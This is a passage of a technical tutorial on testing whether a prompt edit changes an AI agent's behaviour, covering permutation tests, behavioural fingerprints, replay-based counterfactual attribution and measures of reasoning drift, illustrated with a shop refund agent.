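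### Several tasks and several measures

The shop will want to test more than one task. Runs of different tasks differ a lot, so it should measure distances only between runs of the same task, compute E for each task and average the results. It should also shuffle labels only within each task. If it shuffled all the runs together, some shuffles would put most of the refunds in one group and most of the address changes in the other. Those groups would differ for reasons unrelated to the prompt, which would make a real effect harder to detect. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) likewise shuffles the labels of prompt variants separately within each comparison.

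More tasks also make up for having few runs of each. With three runs per version, two tasks have 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of splits, which lowers the smallest possible p-value from 0.1 to 0.01. With twenty tasks, even two runs per version give about 3.5 billion combinations. The usual method is to draw B random shuffles instead of computing every combination, count the number N in which E is at least as large as the observed value, and use p = (1 + N) / (B + 1).

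One run of each task per version is not enough for this test, however many tasks there are. Swapping the version labels of two runs doesn't change the distance between them, and there are no within-version distances to subtract. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) has this limitation because it compares one run with each skill to one run without it. Single runs on many tasks can still be used to test for a difference in a particular direction, such as whether version 2 takes fewer steps.

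A low p-value from this procedure is evidence that the versions differ on the twenty tasks tested. Whether the result applies to the rest of the shop's work depends on how representative those tasks are, and running them more times won't show that.

Testing more measures raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop tests 20 independent measures and accepts any p-value below 0.05, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when the edit had no effect. The Holm correction reduces that chance to 5% or less. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. Suppose three measures have p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.20. The first passes because it is below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The next limit is 0.025, so 0.030 fails and the procedure stops.

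With few runs, this correction can make it impossible for any result to be significant. Four runs per version on one task can't give a p-value below 0.029, but with two measures the smaller p-value has to be below 0.025. It is usually better to choose one main measure before looking at the runs and use the others to suggest what to read.

### AgentAssay's fingerprints

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, avoids comparing runs in pairs. The software reduces each run to a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers covering how often the agent used each tool, the number of steps, the length of the output, errors and recoveries, cost and similar features. It then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions with Hotelling's T-squared test, which extends the ordinary t-test to several numbers at once:

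T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × dᵀ S⁻¹ d

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs under each version, and d is the difference between the two average fingerprints. S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies within a version and which features tend to vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives little weight to differences that are common between runs of the same version. It also prevents double counting when two features, such as steps and cost, usually rise together.

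With one feature, T² is d²/S multiplied by the factor for the number of runs. Suppose runs of version 1 take five steps on average and runs of version 2 take seven, with ten runs of each, so the factor is 5. If the standard deviation within each version is one step, T² is 5 × 4/1 = 20, far above the threshold of about 4.4 for significance at the 5% level. If the standard deviation is four steps, T² is 5 × 4/16 = 1.25, and the same two-step difference could easily be chance.

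Fingerprints take little computation, but like TraceProbe's profiles they ignore the order of steps. The shop would have to add a feature that records whether the agent read the policy before paying.

The test also needs more runs than features. With 14 features and only four runs of each version, S has no inverse. AgentAssay first reduces the fingerprint to a few principal components, which are the combinations of features that vary most. This makes the calculation possible, but it may discard a change in a feature that normally varies little, such as whether the agent reads the policy.

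Bhardwaj claims that fingerprints had 86% power to detect behavioural changes, while pass/fail testing had 0%. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change. Bhardwaj tested four models in shopping, customer-support and coding scenarios, running each of ten combinations of model and scenario 25 times. The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so a pass/fail test was correct to find no drop, and its 0% doesn't measure how well it would detect a real one.

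A worse problem with the 86% is that the experiment, as described, includes no deliberate change to a prompt, tool or model, so there is no way to tell a detection from a false alarm. Bhardwaj writes that tests with injected regressions are still in preparation. If both sets of runs came from the same unchanged agent, an alarm rate of 86% would be a serious fault in a test meant to raise false alarms only 5% of the time. Bhardwaj does not report how often the fingerprint test raised an alarm on identical agents.

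The figure is also uncertain, because the paper's main results table gives 0.86 while other parts give 0.79 and 0.80. The runs were short too. In the paper's other experiments, the models averaged between 106 and 561 tokens per trial, which leaves little room for a trajectory. The claimed 78% reduction in trials is also weak evidence. It comes from a sequential test, which stops as soon as it has enough evidence, and none of the trials it used in this experiment failed.

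Fingerprints may still be a good idea, but the 86% should not count as evidence for them. A fair trial would first split runs of one version into two groups at random, repeatedly, and check that the test reports a difference in about 5% of cases. It would then measure how often the test detects a known edit, such as removing the instruction to check the policy. The shop could do the same with its own measures, and the random splits need only logs it already has.

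### Detectable differences and harmful ones

A low p-value shows that two versions behave differently, not that the new one is worse. The clearest example is an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that closely resembles a prompt edit. They used three programs, GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam, that automatically rewrite a skill and keep the edits that seem to help. All three started from the same hand-written skill. The researchers then ran the original and each rewritten skill three times on separate test tasks, with the same model and scaffold.

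These are the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The three values in each cell are for GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam, in that order.

| Benchmark | Gap between the original's best and worst run (points) | Change in success with the rewritten skills (points) | Input tokens relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5.6 | −1.9, −11.1, −7.4 | 1.34, 1.43, 1.37 |
| τ³-bench | 4.0 | −0.9, +2.7, −1.3 | 1.15, 1.22, 1.09 |
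| AutomationBench | 8.4 | −0.8, −3.3, −0.3 | 1.21, 1.25, 1.08 |

For seven of the nine skills, the success rate changed by less than the gap between runs of the original. The other two were on Terminal-Bench, where the test set had only 18 tasks, so a drop of 11.1 points equals two tasks. The effect on input tokens was much clearer. For eight of the nine skills, every run used more input tokens than any run of the original.

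The trajectories contain an even larger change. Under the original skill, 56% of the calls that changed data on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, were made in the same turn as another such call. Under each rewritten skill, at most 0.3% were. The agent had started making its changes one at a time, as some of the new rules instructed.

Whether that is harmful depends on what the developer cares about. Each extra turn sends the whole conversation to the model again, which raises the cost, but changes made one at a time can't overwrite each other. In a related experiment with GPT-6-Luna, two skills that led the agent to work this way beat the hand-written skill by 6.1 and 7.2 points on the same benchmark. Zhou and colleagues think this rule was probably the reason, though they could not separate its effect from that of the other rules added with it.

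For pass rates, Bhardwaj's AgentAssay reports a regression only if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the developer has chosen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes that repeated runs alone can't establish that a difference is large enough to matter. AgentAssay can also return "inconclusive" when there are too few runs, instead of treating the absence of a significant drop as a pass.

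A minimum is harder to set for trajectories, because a distance of 0.70 doesn't translate into money or complaints. The shop would learn more from counting the event it is worried about. Suppose the agent pays the refund before reading the policy in one of ten runs of version 1 and eight of ten runs of version 2. Randomly shuffling the version labels would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, only about 0.5% of the time. If the counts were four and six, it would happen about 66% of the time. In the first case, the shop would have good evidence that the rewrite encourages early refunds, and it could then decide whether faster service is worth the risk.

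A harmful difference can also be too rare to detect. If version 2 makes the agent skip the policy check entirely in 2% of runs, ten runs will contain no such case about 82% of the time. The shop would need about 300 runs without a single case to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. For an action this costly, the shop would do better to have the scaffold block refunds until the agent has read the policy.

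## Testing whether a divergence changed the result

Two aligned logs can show that run B paid the refund before it read the policy, but not whether that changed the result. A reviewer's impression isn't enough to tell either, because, as *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out, annotators may consistently judge a step defective when it has no identifiable effect on the final outcome. Finding out requires changing the step and letting the agent continue from there.

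In a method researchers call replay, a developer restores a recorded run up to a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue to the end. The developer repeats this many times and compares the results with those of continuations in which the developer changed nothing.

For the lamp, the shop could restore run B to the moment before the refund and make the agent read the policy instead. If the agent still paid 40 dollars in nearly every continuation, the early payment would not have mattered on order 4417. However, a replay tests a step on only one task, and the result may differ on an order that the policy excludes.

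### Replacing one action

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed its task. They gave each failed run to 13 language models, and each model named one step and a replacement action. The software restored the back office to its state before that step, carried out the replacement, and had the original agent continue five times. The score for a replacement is:

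effect = (share of successes after the replacement) − (share of successes after repeating the original action)

The subtracted share comes from a placebo, which restarts the run at the same step but keeps the agent's original action. Developers need it because agents often recover on a second try. Canale and Soulis chose tasks on which the agent had failed repeatedly, yet when they restarted the runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, a developer would credit those successes to their change.

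In one run, an agent spent 44 steps working out compensation for late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the models proposed a corrected email at step 43, and all five continuations from each correction succeeded. With the original email, one in five succeeded, so the correction raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of the continuations from that change succeeded, compared with three of five when the agent repeated its original refund.

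The placebo did better at step 42 than at step 43. That could be chance, but the likely reason is that a restart at step 42 lets the agent write the email again, while a restart at step 43 begins with the faulty email. This makes it harder to blame a particular step, as later examples show.

Five continuations are also a small sample. If the change had no effect, a gap as large as five successes against one would still arise by chance about 5% of the time, and one as large as four against one about 21% of the time. Canale and Soulis average over 62 runs, so this is less of a problem for them than for a developer investigating a single run.

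### Giving both prompts the same history

Replacing an action tests a step, whereas the shop wants to test a prompt. The closest design keeps the recorded history fixed, shows it to the model under each prompt version, and compares what the model does next:

- a₁ ~ M(· | prompt version 1, h)
- a₂ ~ M(· | prompt version 2, h)

Here M is the model, h is the shared history, and a₁ and a₂ are the next actions, sampled several times each.

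Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* for changes to the context that the scaffold assembles for the model. They copy the context at one decision and edit the copy, for example by removing some earlier content or adding a short note. They then sample the next action up to five times from each version. They prefer this to rerunning the whole task because a rerun costs more and its later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

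In the lamp example, both runs begin with `get_order`, so the shop could restore the history just after that call. It would contain the customer's message, the call and the order record. The shop would then ask for the next action 20 times under each version. Suppose these are the results:

| Next action | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `read_policy` | 17 | 4 |
| `get_customer` | 2 | 9 |
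| `issue_refund` | 1 | 7 |

If the prompt had no effect, a gap of 17 to 4 or larger would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The history is identical under both prompts, unlike in two complete runs that have already diverged, so the difference must come from the prompt. The test takes only 40 model calls. It issues no refunds because the scaffold records each proposed tool call without executing it.

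The shop could repeat the test one step later, using run B's history after the customer lookup. If version 1 reads the policy in 16 of 20 cases and version 2 in 5 of 20, the lookup made little difference to either version. That would be evidence that the lookup was a harmless extra step, which the logs alone could not provide.

A difference in the next action may not affect the outcome. In the nine cases where version 2 looks up the customer, the agent might still read the policy before paying. Li, Xu and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which measures only how sensitive the next action is to the edit.

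### Histories that the new prompt would rarely produce

Under version 2, the agent may seldom reach a history recorded under version 1. This isn't a problem right after `get_order`, because runs under both versions start with that call. But the shop might test the prompts later, after run A has read the policy and viewed the photo. In the example, the agent under version 2 reads the policy right after `get_order` in only 4 of 20 cases. If it then views the photo half the time, it reaches this history directly in about one run in ten. A difference found there would be weak evidence of how the agent usually behaves under version 2.

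The history can also carry over patterns from the earlier version. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), which studies agents whose model changes between sessions, notes that an unedited history preserves how the earlier model reasoned and acted. With a prompt edit, run A's log might include the line "I need to check the policy before refunding." The model would read the old instruction even under version 2, making the two versions look more alike than they are. Removing the reasoning reduces this problem but may also remove intermediate results the agent needs. It would be sensible to take histories from runs of both versions and report the results separately.

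Some tools go further and replay a whole run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay, in which an agent with a new model or prompt works through a recorded investigation using the recorded tool results. A report then compares the agent's conclusions with the original ones at each step and at the end. The replay makes no calls to live systems, but it works only while the agent asks for information that is in the recording. Under version 2, for example, the agent might ask for the customer's record at step 2, where the recording contains only the policy page.

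*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) warns against correcting an error in the history when the error has also changed the outside world. If the shop deleted the early refund from run B's messages but left it in the database, the agent could look up the order and find a refund that, according to its messages, it never made, which would not happen in a normal run.

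### Finding the step that decided the outcome

To learn whether a change affects the outcome, the developer has to let the agent continue. The effects can spread quickly. In a test with web agents, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the option that the agent had chosen at its first step. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28.1% of pairs. Some of that disagreement might also appear between two unaltered runs, so the 71.9% disagreement rate is an upper limit on the effect of the removal.

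Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines five changes that a developer can make at a step before letting the agent continue. This is how they would apply to run B:

| Name | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | The model chooses its action again | Draw step 3 again, which may or may not produce a refund |
| `do_action` | The developer sets the action | Read the policy instead of paying |
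| `do_observation` | The developer replaces the tool's result | Have the customer lookup return ten earlier refund claims |
| `do_context` | The developer edits the history | Delete a line about resolving the complaint quickly |
| `do_policy` | Another model takes over from this step | Use a larger model from step 3 on |

"Policy" in the last of these names means whatever chooses the actions, not the shop's refund policy. Swapping the prompt is closest to `do_context`, because Shah counts the system prompt as part of the state the agent decides from.

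Changing a tool's result can reveal the influence of steps that look unimportant. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied a search agent on 1,000 questions, removing one document at a time from the search results and replaying the rest of the run. One question asked for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage named the governor but not the party, so a model reading only that passage could not answer. The agent still needed the name for its next search. In 35.7% of 23,322 such tests, the removed document was useless to a model reading it alone, but removing it made the agent's run worse overall. That share includes very small effects, some of which may be noise, but it is still a good reason to test run B's customer lookup before dismissing it.

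Shah applies `do_resample` to each step in turn to find the one responsible for a failure. The earlier steps stay as recorded, and the agent continues many times from the redrawn step. However, redrawing an early step also redraws every later step.

Suppose that under version 2 the agent looks up an order, looks up the customer, refunds the order even though the policy excludes it, and sends an email. At the third step, the agent issues the refund immediately half the time, and otherwise reads the policy and refuses. If the developer redraws the first step, the agent calls `get_order` again, as it always does. But it also chooses its third step again, and avoids the wrong refund in half the continuations. The order lookup therefore appears to have an effect of 50 percentage points, the same as the refund.

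Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, the first three steps each have an effect of 50 points. Redrawing the email has no effect, because the agent has already paid. The rule therefore selects the refund, the last step where a different choice could still have made the run succeed.

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so testing one step at a time assigns full blame to each. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every combination of the other steps being kept or redrawn. In an artificial run with this kind of failure, the two responsible steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step received about 0. The total was close to the correct value of 0.91. Shah tested both methods only on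 artificial examples with known answers, so their accuracy on real agents is still unknown.

### Fresh or fixed randomness

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale shows how badly effect sizes can mislead when the later steps are redrawn. The demonstration uses a chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1:

- An idle step x is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- A retrieval r is a coin flip that affects the result.
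- Another idle step z is also a coin flip that affects nothing.
- A tool call c copies r with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1.

The result is y = 0.5r + 0.5c. In the recorded run, r and c are both 1, so y is 1.

If a developer redraws x and everything after it, r becomes a new coin flip. r and c then both average 0.5, so y averages 0.5 and the effect of x is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing r gives the same effect. Redrawing z leaves r at 1, and c is 1 in 90% of continuations, so y averages 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and the effect is −0.05. Redrawing c also gives −0.05. The idle steps x and z therefore get the same scores as r and c, which do affect the result.

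Mahale instead keeps the later randomness as it was in the recorded run. Redrawing x then doesn't change the result, because r comes out as before. Redrawing r does change the result, because c still copies r. The last column of this table shows what the placebo from *ReplayRCA* would give on the same chain.

| Step | Fresh randomness | Later randomness fixed | Fresh randomness, minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
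| Idle step x | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval r | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Idle step z | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call c | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale also proves that fixing the randomness can hide the effect of a step that matters. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, so one of them is 1, the other is 0, and y is 0.5. If the developer changes r and keeps the randomness fixed, c flips too and y stays at 0.5. The retrieval's measured effect is then exactly zero, like that of an idle step, even though it contributes half the result. The effects cancel exactly only because r and c have equal weight. Something similar could happen in a real agent if a document supported approving a refund but also caused a later check to flag it.

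Mahale ran both rules on 60 simulated runs of the chain. Shah's rule selected the tool call every time. Mahale's rule, which chooses the step with the largest effect under fixed randomness, selected the retrieval instead in 52 runs. Mahale says neither rule is wrong, because they are for different questions. Shah's finds where the outcome became inevitable, and Mahale's finds the step whose own action made the difference. A shop would want Shah's rule when deciding where to block a bad refund, but would probably care more about Mahale's when rewriting the prompt.

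The placebo avoids both problems in this example. The developer repeats the original action, redraws everything after it, and subtracts the average of the new results instead of the one recorded result. For x, both averages are 0.5, so the effect is zero. For r, they are 0.5 and 0.95, which gives −0.45. The figure is the same when the recorded tool call happened to do the opposite of the retrieval. This method measures a step's average effect over many possible continuations, which is what matters for choosing a prompt. It does not measure what would have happened in one particular run.

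It is also much easier to do than fixing the randomness of a language model, which requires control over how the model samples each token. Sharing random numbers is not enough once the two contexts differ. In Mahale's simulations with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two moderately different sets of token probabilities led to the same token in as few as 0.44% of draws that shared a random number. A better way of linking the draws raised this to 82%, but it needs both sets of probabilities at every step, which developers who use a hosted model rarely have.

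### When the last step decides

Sometimes an agent's earlier steps don't determine the outcome. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested this with a medical agent that interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. For each of four models, they took ten runs on each of 20 cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They kept everything before the final diagnosis in each run and had the model diagnose the patient ten more times.

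| Model | All ten right or all ten wrong (% of runs) | Between 20% and 80% right (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 28 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95 | 3 |

For the first three models, the same interview and test results could lead to either a right or a wrong diagnosis in 17% to 34% of runs. Someone comparing a successful and a failed run from this group could easily blame an early question when the outcome was still undecided at the last step. The result for GPT-5.6-Terra suggests that stronger models may have this problem less often. Gill and colleagues chose cases with mixed outcomes, so these percentages would presumably be lower across all cases.

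It would be wise to resample the final answer a few times before investigating an early divergence, since each sample takes only one model call and no tools. This is less useful in the lamp example, because the agent has already paid the refund by the time it writes its last message.

### Turning a failed run into a regression test

Replay can also show whether a fix works. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. In its "cut-point replay", a developer chooses which of these to run live with new code, and the software supplies the recorded outputs for the rest.

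In one of the six test incidents, the agent refunded 4,417 dollars for a lamp because it used the order number as the refund amount. The developer adds a limit to the refund tool. The test runs the new tool on the model's recorded request and checks that the tool refuses it. For all six incidents, the tests correctly failed the original code and passed both the fix and a harmless edit.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see how many the tests would catch. Cut-point replay caught 51. Of the 141 it missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input and 31 changed only details such as a status label. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through. A comparison method that used the recorded output for every step caught none of the 192 because it never ran the tools.

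This approach suits changes to tools and scaffolds better than changes to prompts. After a prompt edit, the model call has to run live, which costs money and can give a different result each time. Chawla and Koul used simulated models, so their study doesn't show how stable such tests would be. Chronicle stops the replay if the number of calls to a recorded step changes, but it doesn't detect a change of order that leaves the counts the same. It could therefore miss a policy check that moved from before the refund to after it. The shop could still use Chronicle to test a rule in the scaffold that blocks refunds until the agent has read the policy.

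### Restoring the world, and paying for it

A replay has to restore more than the message history. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services also require snapshots of the environment. The shop can reset a test database, but it can't take back an email or a bank transfer. It would need a test copy of the payment system, an outbox that doesn't send anything, and a saved copy of the policy page. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope, and Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox for destructive tools.

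Even a careful snapshot may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed procedure in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Every restored state matched the saved one exactly, but 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original when 5% of calls failed, and 20 differed when 20% failed. The snapshot did not include the current position in the random number sequence that determined which calls would fail. Once they saved that too, all 24 continuations matched.

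Two obvious checks would have missed this fault. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, because they all had the same wrong position in the sequence. The final grade never changed, because the procedure retried each failed call until it worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend restoring a run without editing it and measuring how closely it matches the original. Canale and Soulis include a similar safeguard in *ReplayRCA*, where the software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result is identical before making a change.

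Exact agreement is probably unattainable with a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests with the same seed, one hosted model reproduced none of four calls, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34. Four calls are a very small sample, but the result fits the known effects of batching on hosted models. To compare average outcomes, the shop only needs restored runs to succeed about as often as uninterrupted ones, which it can check by counting the successes in each group.

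The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. Suppose a run has 24 steps, about the average in Bouzenia and Pradel's logs, and a developer tests every step with 20 altered continuations and 20 placebos. Each of the 960 continuations covers about half the run on average, so the total is equivalent to roughly 500 full runs. The results would still be imprecise, because if about half the continuations succeed, the difference in success rate between two sets of 20 has a margin of error of around 31 percentage points. With 100 in each set, the margin is still about 14 points.

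*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method for training coding agents, saves money by testing only selected steps, with one new continuation for each. One continuation may be enough for training, which can average over many runs, but it can't show whether a particular step mattered. The shop would do better to concentrate its continuations on one or two steps. It could use the alignment to choose those steps, compare the next actions under both prompts there, and run full continuations only where the actions clearly differ.

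## Comparing the reasoning between tool calls

When the shop replays a step and compares the next actions, it ignores the text that the model writes before each action. Developers disagree about whether that text is worth comparing.

Docker's *replay* (2026), a package for comparing two recorded agent sessions, documented on the site pkg.go.dev, compares only tool calls. Its developers argue that two runs of a task nearly always word things differently while doing exactly the same work, so a comparison of the prose would report a difference almost every time. The software goes through both sessions turn by turn, including turns taken by sub-agents. It stops at the first turn where the tools or arguments differ, or where one run ends before the other. The report can include the text around that turn, but the text has no effect on where the software stops. (The latest version of the module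 no longer includes this package.)

This approach counts two runs with the same calls as identical even if their final answers disagree. Gupta, Bhatia and Li found 185 such pairs in their search system. So a developer must at least compare the final answers separately.

Other researchers do use the reasoning. One audit of agent skills matches steps by the intent expressed in the text, and Zhang and Guo check the text for drift that begins before any action changes. Suppose both lamp runs had looked up the customer at step 2, but the model had planned to read the policy next in one run and to pay next in the other. The calls would match at that step, and only the text would show that the runs were about to diverge. Docker's argument is convincing for wording, but whether it also applies to intent depends on how well software can recognise the same intent in different words.

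### Measuring how alike two thoughts are

The cheapest method in common use is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It turns each text into a list of word weights. A word that occurs c times in a thought, and in n of the N thoughts in the collection, gets the weight:

w = c × ln(N / n)

In a collection of 1,000 thoughts, a single "refund" that appears in 900 of them would have a weight of about 0.1, while a "warranty" that appears in 10 would have a weight of about 4.6. Rare words therefore count for much more than common ones. The similarity of two thoughts with weights u and v is the same cosine that Gupta, Bhatia and Li computed from plain word counts:

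cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

These two invented pairs show how this can go wrong.

| | One run | The other run | Intent | TF-IDF cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | I should check the policy before I refund the lamp. | I should refund the lamp before I check the policy. | Different | 1 |
| Pair 2 | I should check the policy before I refund the lamp. | No payment yet: our rules on damaged goods come first. | Same | 0 |

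The thoughts in pair 1 contain exactly the same words, so TF-IDF gives them a perfect similarity score even though they describe opposite plans. The thoughts in pair 2 describe the same plan in different words and score zero. Changing the threshold can't help, because the opposite plans still score higher than the matching ones.

The second method uses embeddings. A neural network converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and it is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software again takes the cosine. This should raise the score for pair 2, because "policy" and "rules" mean nearly the same thing here. But pair 1 would probably still score higher, since its sentences share a subject and use the same words. Embeddings are good at finding thoughts on the same topic, which is less useful when nearly every thought in a run is about one refund.

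The third method is to have a language model judge the thoughts. For the lamp, the question could be whether the agent plans to read the policy before it pays. A capable model should get both pairs right. Asking about each thought separately would be better than showing the judge both at once, because their order can affect the verdict, as it did in the audit by Li, Yu and colleagues.

The judge also needs a rule for what counts as a change in reasoning. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which studies how a stored memory about a user affects a model's reasoning, asks its human annotators to find the earliest step whose reasoning would be different without the memory. A step that only mentions or repeats the memory doesn't count. By this rule, if the agent under version 2 of the shop's prompt thinks "I should resolve this quickly, so let me read the policy", that thought would not count as influenced if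 the agent would have read the policy anyway. An annotator can only guess whether it would have, but the shop can remove the instruction and run the step again.

The vendor also determines how much reasoning is available to compare. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews vendors' oversight features as of May 2026, lists a Google console that displays the model's thinking beside its response. It also lists a Claude setting that lets the model decide on each request whether to think and how much. If the shop changed a display setting between its two prompt versions, or if the model skipped its thinking on some steps, someone comparing the text could mistake a change in what the log contained for a change in reasoning.

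### AgentDiff: rewording the request

The most detailed study of reasoning drift is AgentDiff, which Zhang and Guo first released in May 2026. It rewords each user question, not the system prompt, in five ways intended to leave the correct answer unchanged. The last column of the table gives the average edit distance between the original and the reworded question, counted in characters and divided by length.

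| Rewording | What changes | Kind | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The whole question, except names, numbers and units | Meaning-bearing | 0.480 |
| Synonyms | Two or three common verbs or adjectives | Meaning-bearing | 0.257 |
| Reordering | The order of sentences or clauses | Presentation | 0.284 |
| Formatting | The layout, for example bullet points | Presentation | 0.078 |
| Distractor | One added sentence that is irrelevant | Presentation | 0.485 |

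"Meaning-bearing" is a slightly confusing name, because these rewrites are supposed to preserve the meaning. It refers to the words they change.

The main study covers 68 cells, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a scaffold. Ten models answered questions from GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents). Each model ran in two scaffolds, either reasoning step by step before answering or alternating between thoughts and actions (ReAct). These combinations make 60 cells, and the other eight are extra configurations. The study included 1,530 original runs and about 11,150 runs on reworded questions.

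For each rewording, Zhang and Guo calculated how often the agent's final answer differed from its answer to the original question. They then subtracted the average rate for the three presentation changes from the average rate for the two meaning-bearing rewrites. The paraphrases changed far more text than the formatting did, so they sorted the rewordings in each cell into ten bands by edit distance and took equal numbers of both kinds from each band. After matching, answers changed 19.69 percentage points more often under meaning-bearing rewrites, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. Without matching, the gap was 18.90 points.

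But the gap averaged 11.10 points in the 48 cells without Qwen models, which implies roughly 40 points in the other 20. A small Qwen model also wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and a larger one checked that they preserved the answer. The presentation changes only had to pass a mechanical check of numbers, units and question words. If some paraphrases altered the question, the agent would have been right to change its answer, but those cases would still have widened the gap.

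The result may also depend on which model judges whether an answer has changed. A second model re-judged 1,486 of the first judge's decisions, and the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, so 0.50 is moderate agreement. An earlier version of the paper reports that, under the second judge, the gap was positive in only 20 of the 36 cells in that sample. That is close to half, which makes the 64 out of 68 seem less reliable.

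### Cascade depth

To see how the effect spreads, Zhang and Guo collected 1,800 new trajectories from an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they had kept out of the main study. They measured cascade depth, the number of consecutive steps after the first divergence that match no later step of the original run.

Suppose the original run is O P V R E, and the run on the reworded request is O C G V R E, where G is another new step. The runs first differ at C. The next step, G, matches nothing later in the original, but the step after it, V, does, so the cascade depth is 1. If the second run had been O C G H I J and never returned to the original route, the depth would be 4. The measure is meant to distinguish a brief detour from a change that affects the rest of the run.

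The depth depends heavily on the rule for matching steps. The strictest rule in the paper requires identical text, apart from spacing. Since wording nearly always varies, hardly any steps would match, and the depth would mostly measure the number of steps left in the run. Zhang and Guo therefore also use TF-IDF cosine similarity with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

In the new trajectories, cascades were on average 0.17 steps deeper under meaning-bearing rewrites than under presentation changes. From step 2 onward, the cosine similarity between the thoughts in the original and reworded runs was also 5.6 to 10.5 points lower under meaning-bearing rewrites, on a scale of 100. Zhang and Guo report that the first action stayed the same, and they call this pattern stealth divergence. It would be a problem for Docker's approach, because comparing actions would reveal the drift late or never.

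One reason for caution is that the comparison matched thoughts by position. If meaning-bearing rewrites only made the agent insert a step at position 2 slightly more often, similarity would fall from step 2 onward even if the later reasoning were the same. Aligning the steps before comparing the thoughts would test this.

Their evidence that the first action stays unchanged is also weaker than it seems. Part of it is a comparison of thoughts at step 1, which found no significant difference between the two kinds of rewording (p = 0.12). The result could be the same if both kinds changed the first step equally often.

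The new trajectories also don't explain the large gap in answers. Zhang and Guo had predicted a gap in four cells with the eleventh model, but the gap there averaged only 1.08 points, compared with 13.0 points in similar cells of the main study. The paper's summary gives an average of 10.0 points for both sets together, but 12 of those 16 cells come from the main study. So the researchers found the drift in thoughts in a model whose answers were barely affected. In the original ten models, where answers did change, the effect on cascade depth is clear only on GSM8K.

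One circulating version of the study retracts its claims that meaning-bearing rewrites make runs diverge earlier and make agents correct themselves less often. Both predictions about mechanism failed in the new trajectories. Runs diverged 0.16 steps later under these rewrites, and agents corrected themselves in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.0% under presentation changes, a difference that could easily be chance. The third and current version, from August 2026, still reports both results in an appendix but no longer uses the word "retracted".

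AgentDiff is indirect evidence for someone editing a system prompt, because its rewrites should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, while the shop rewrote its prompt to change that behaviour. Most of the tasks are also mathematics problems with few real actions, so text makes up an unusually large share of the trajectories. The study is most relevant to version 1b, the control prompt that gives the old instructions in new words. The shop has a good reason to measure how much this rewording changes the reasoning before interpreting any change under version 2.

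### Whether the text reflects what drives the action

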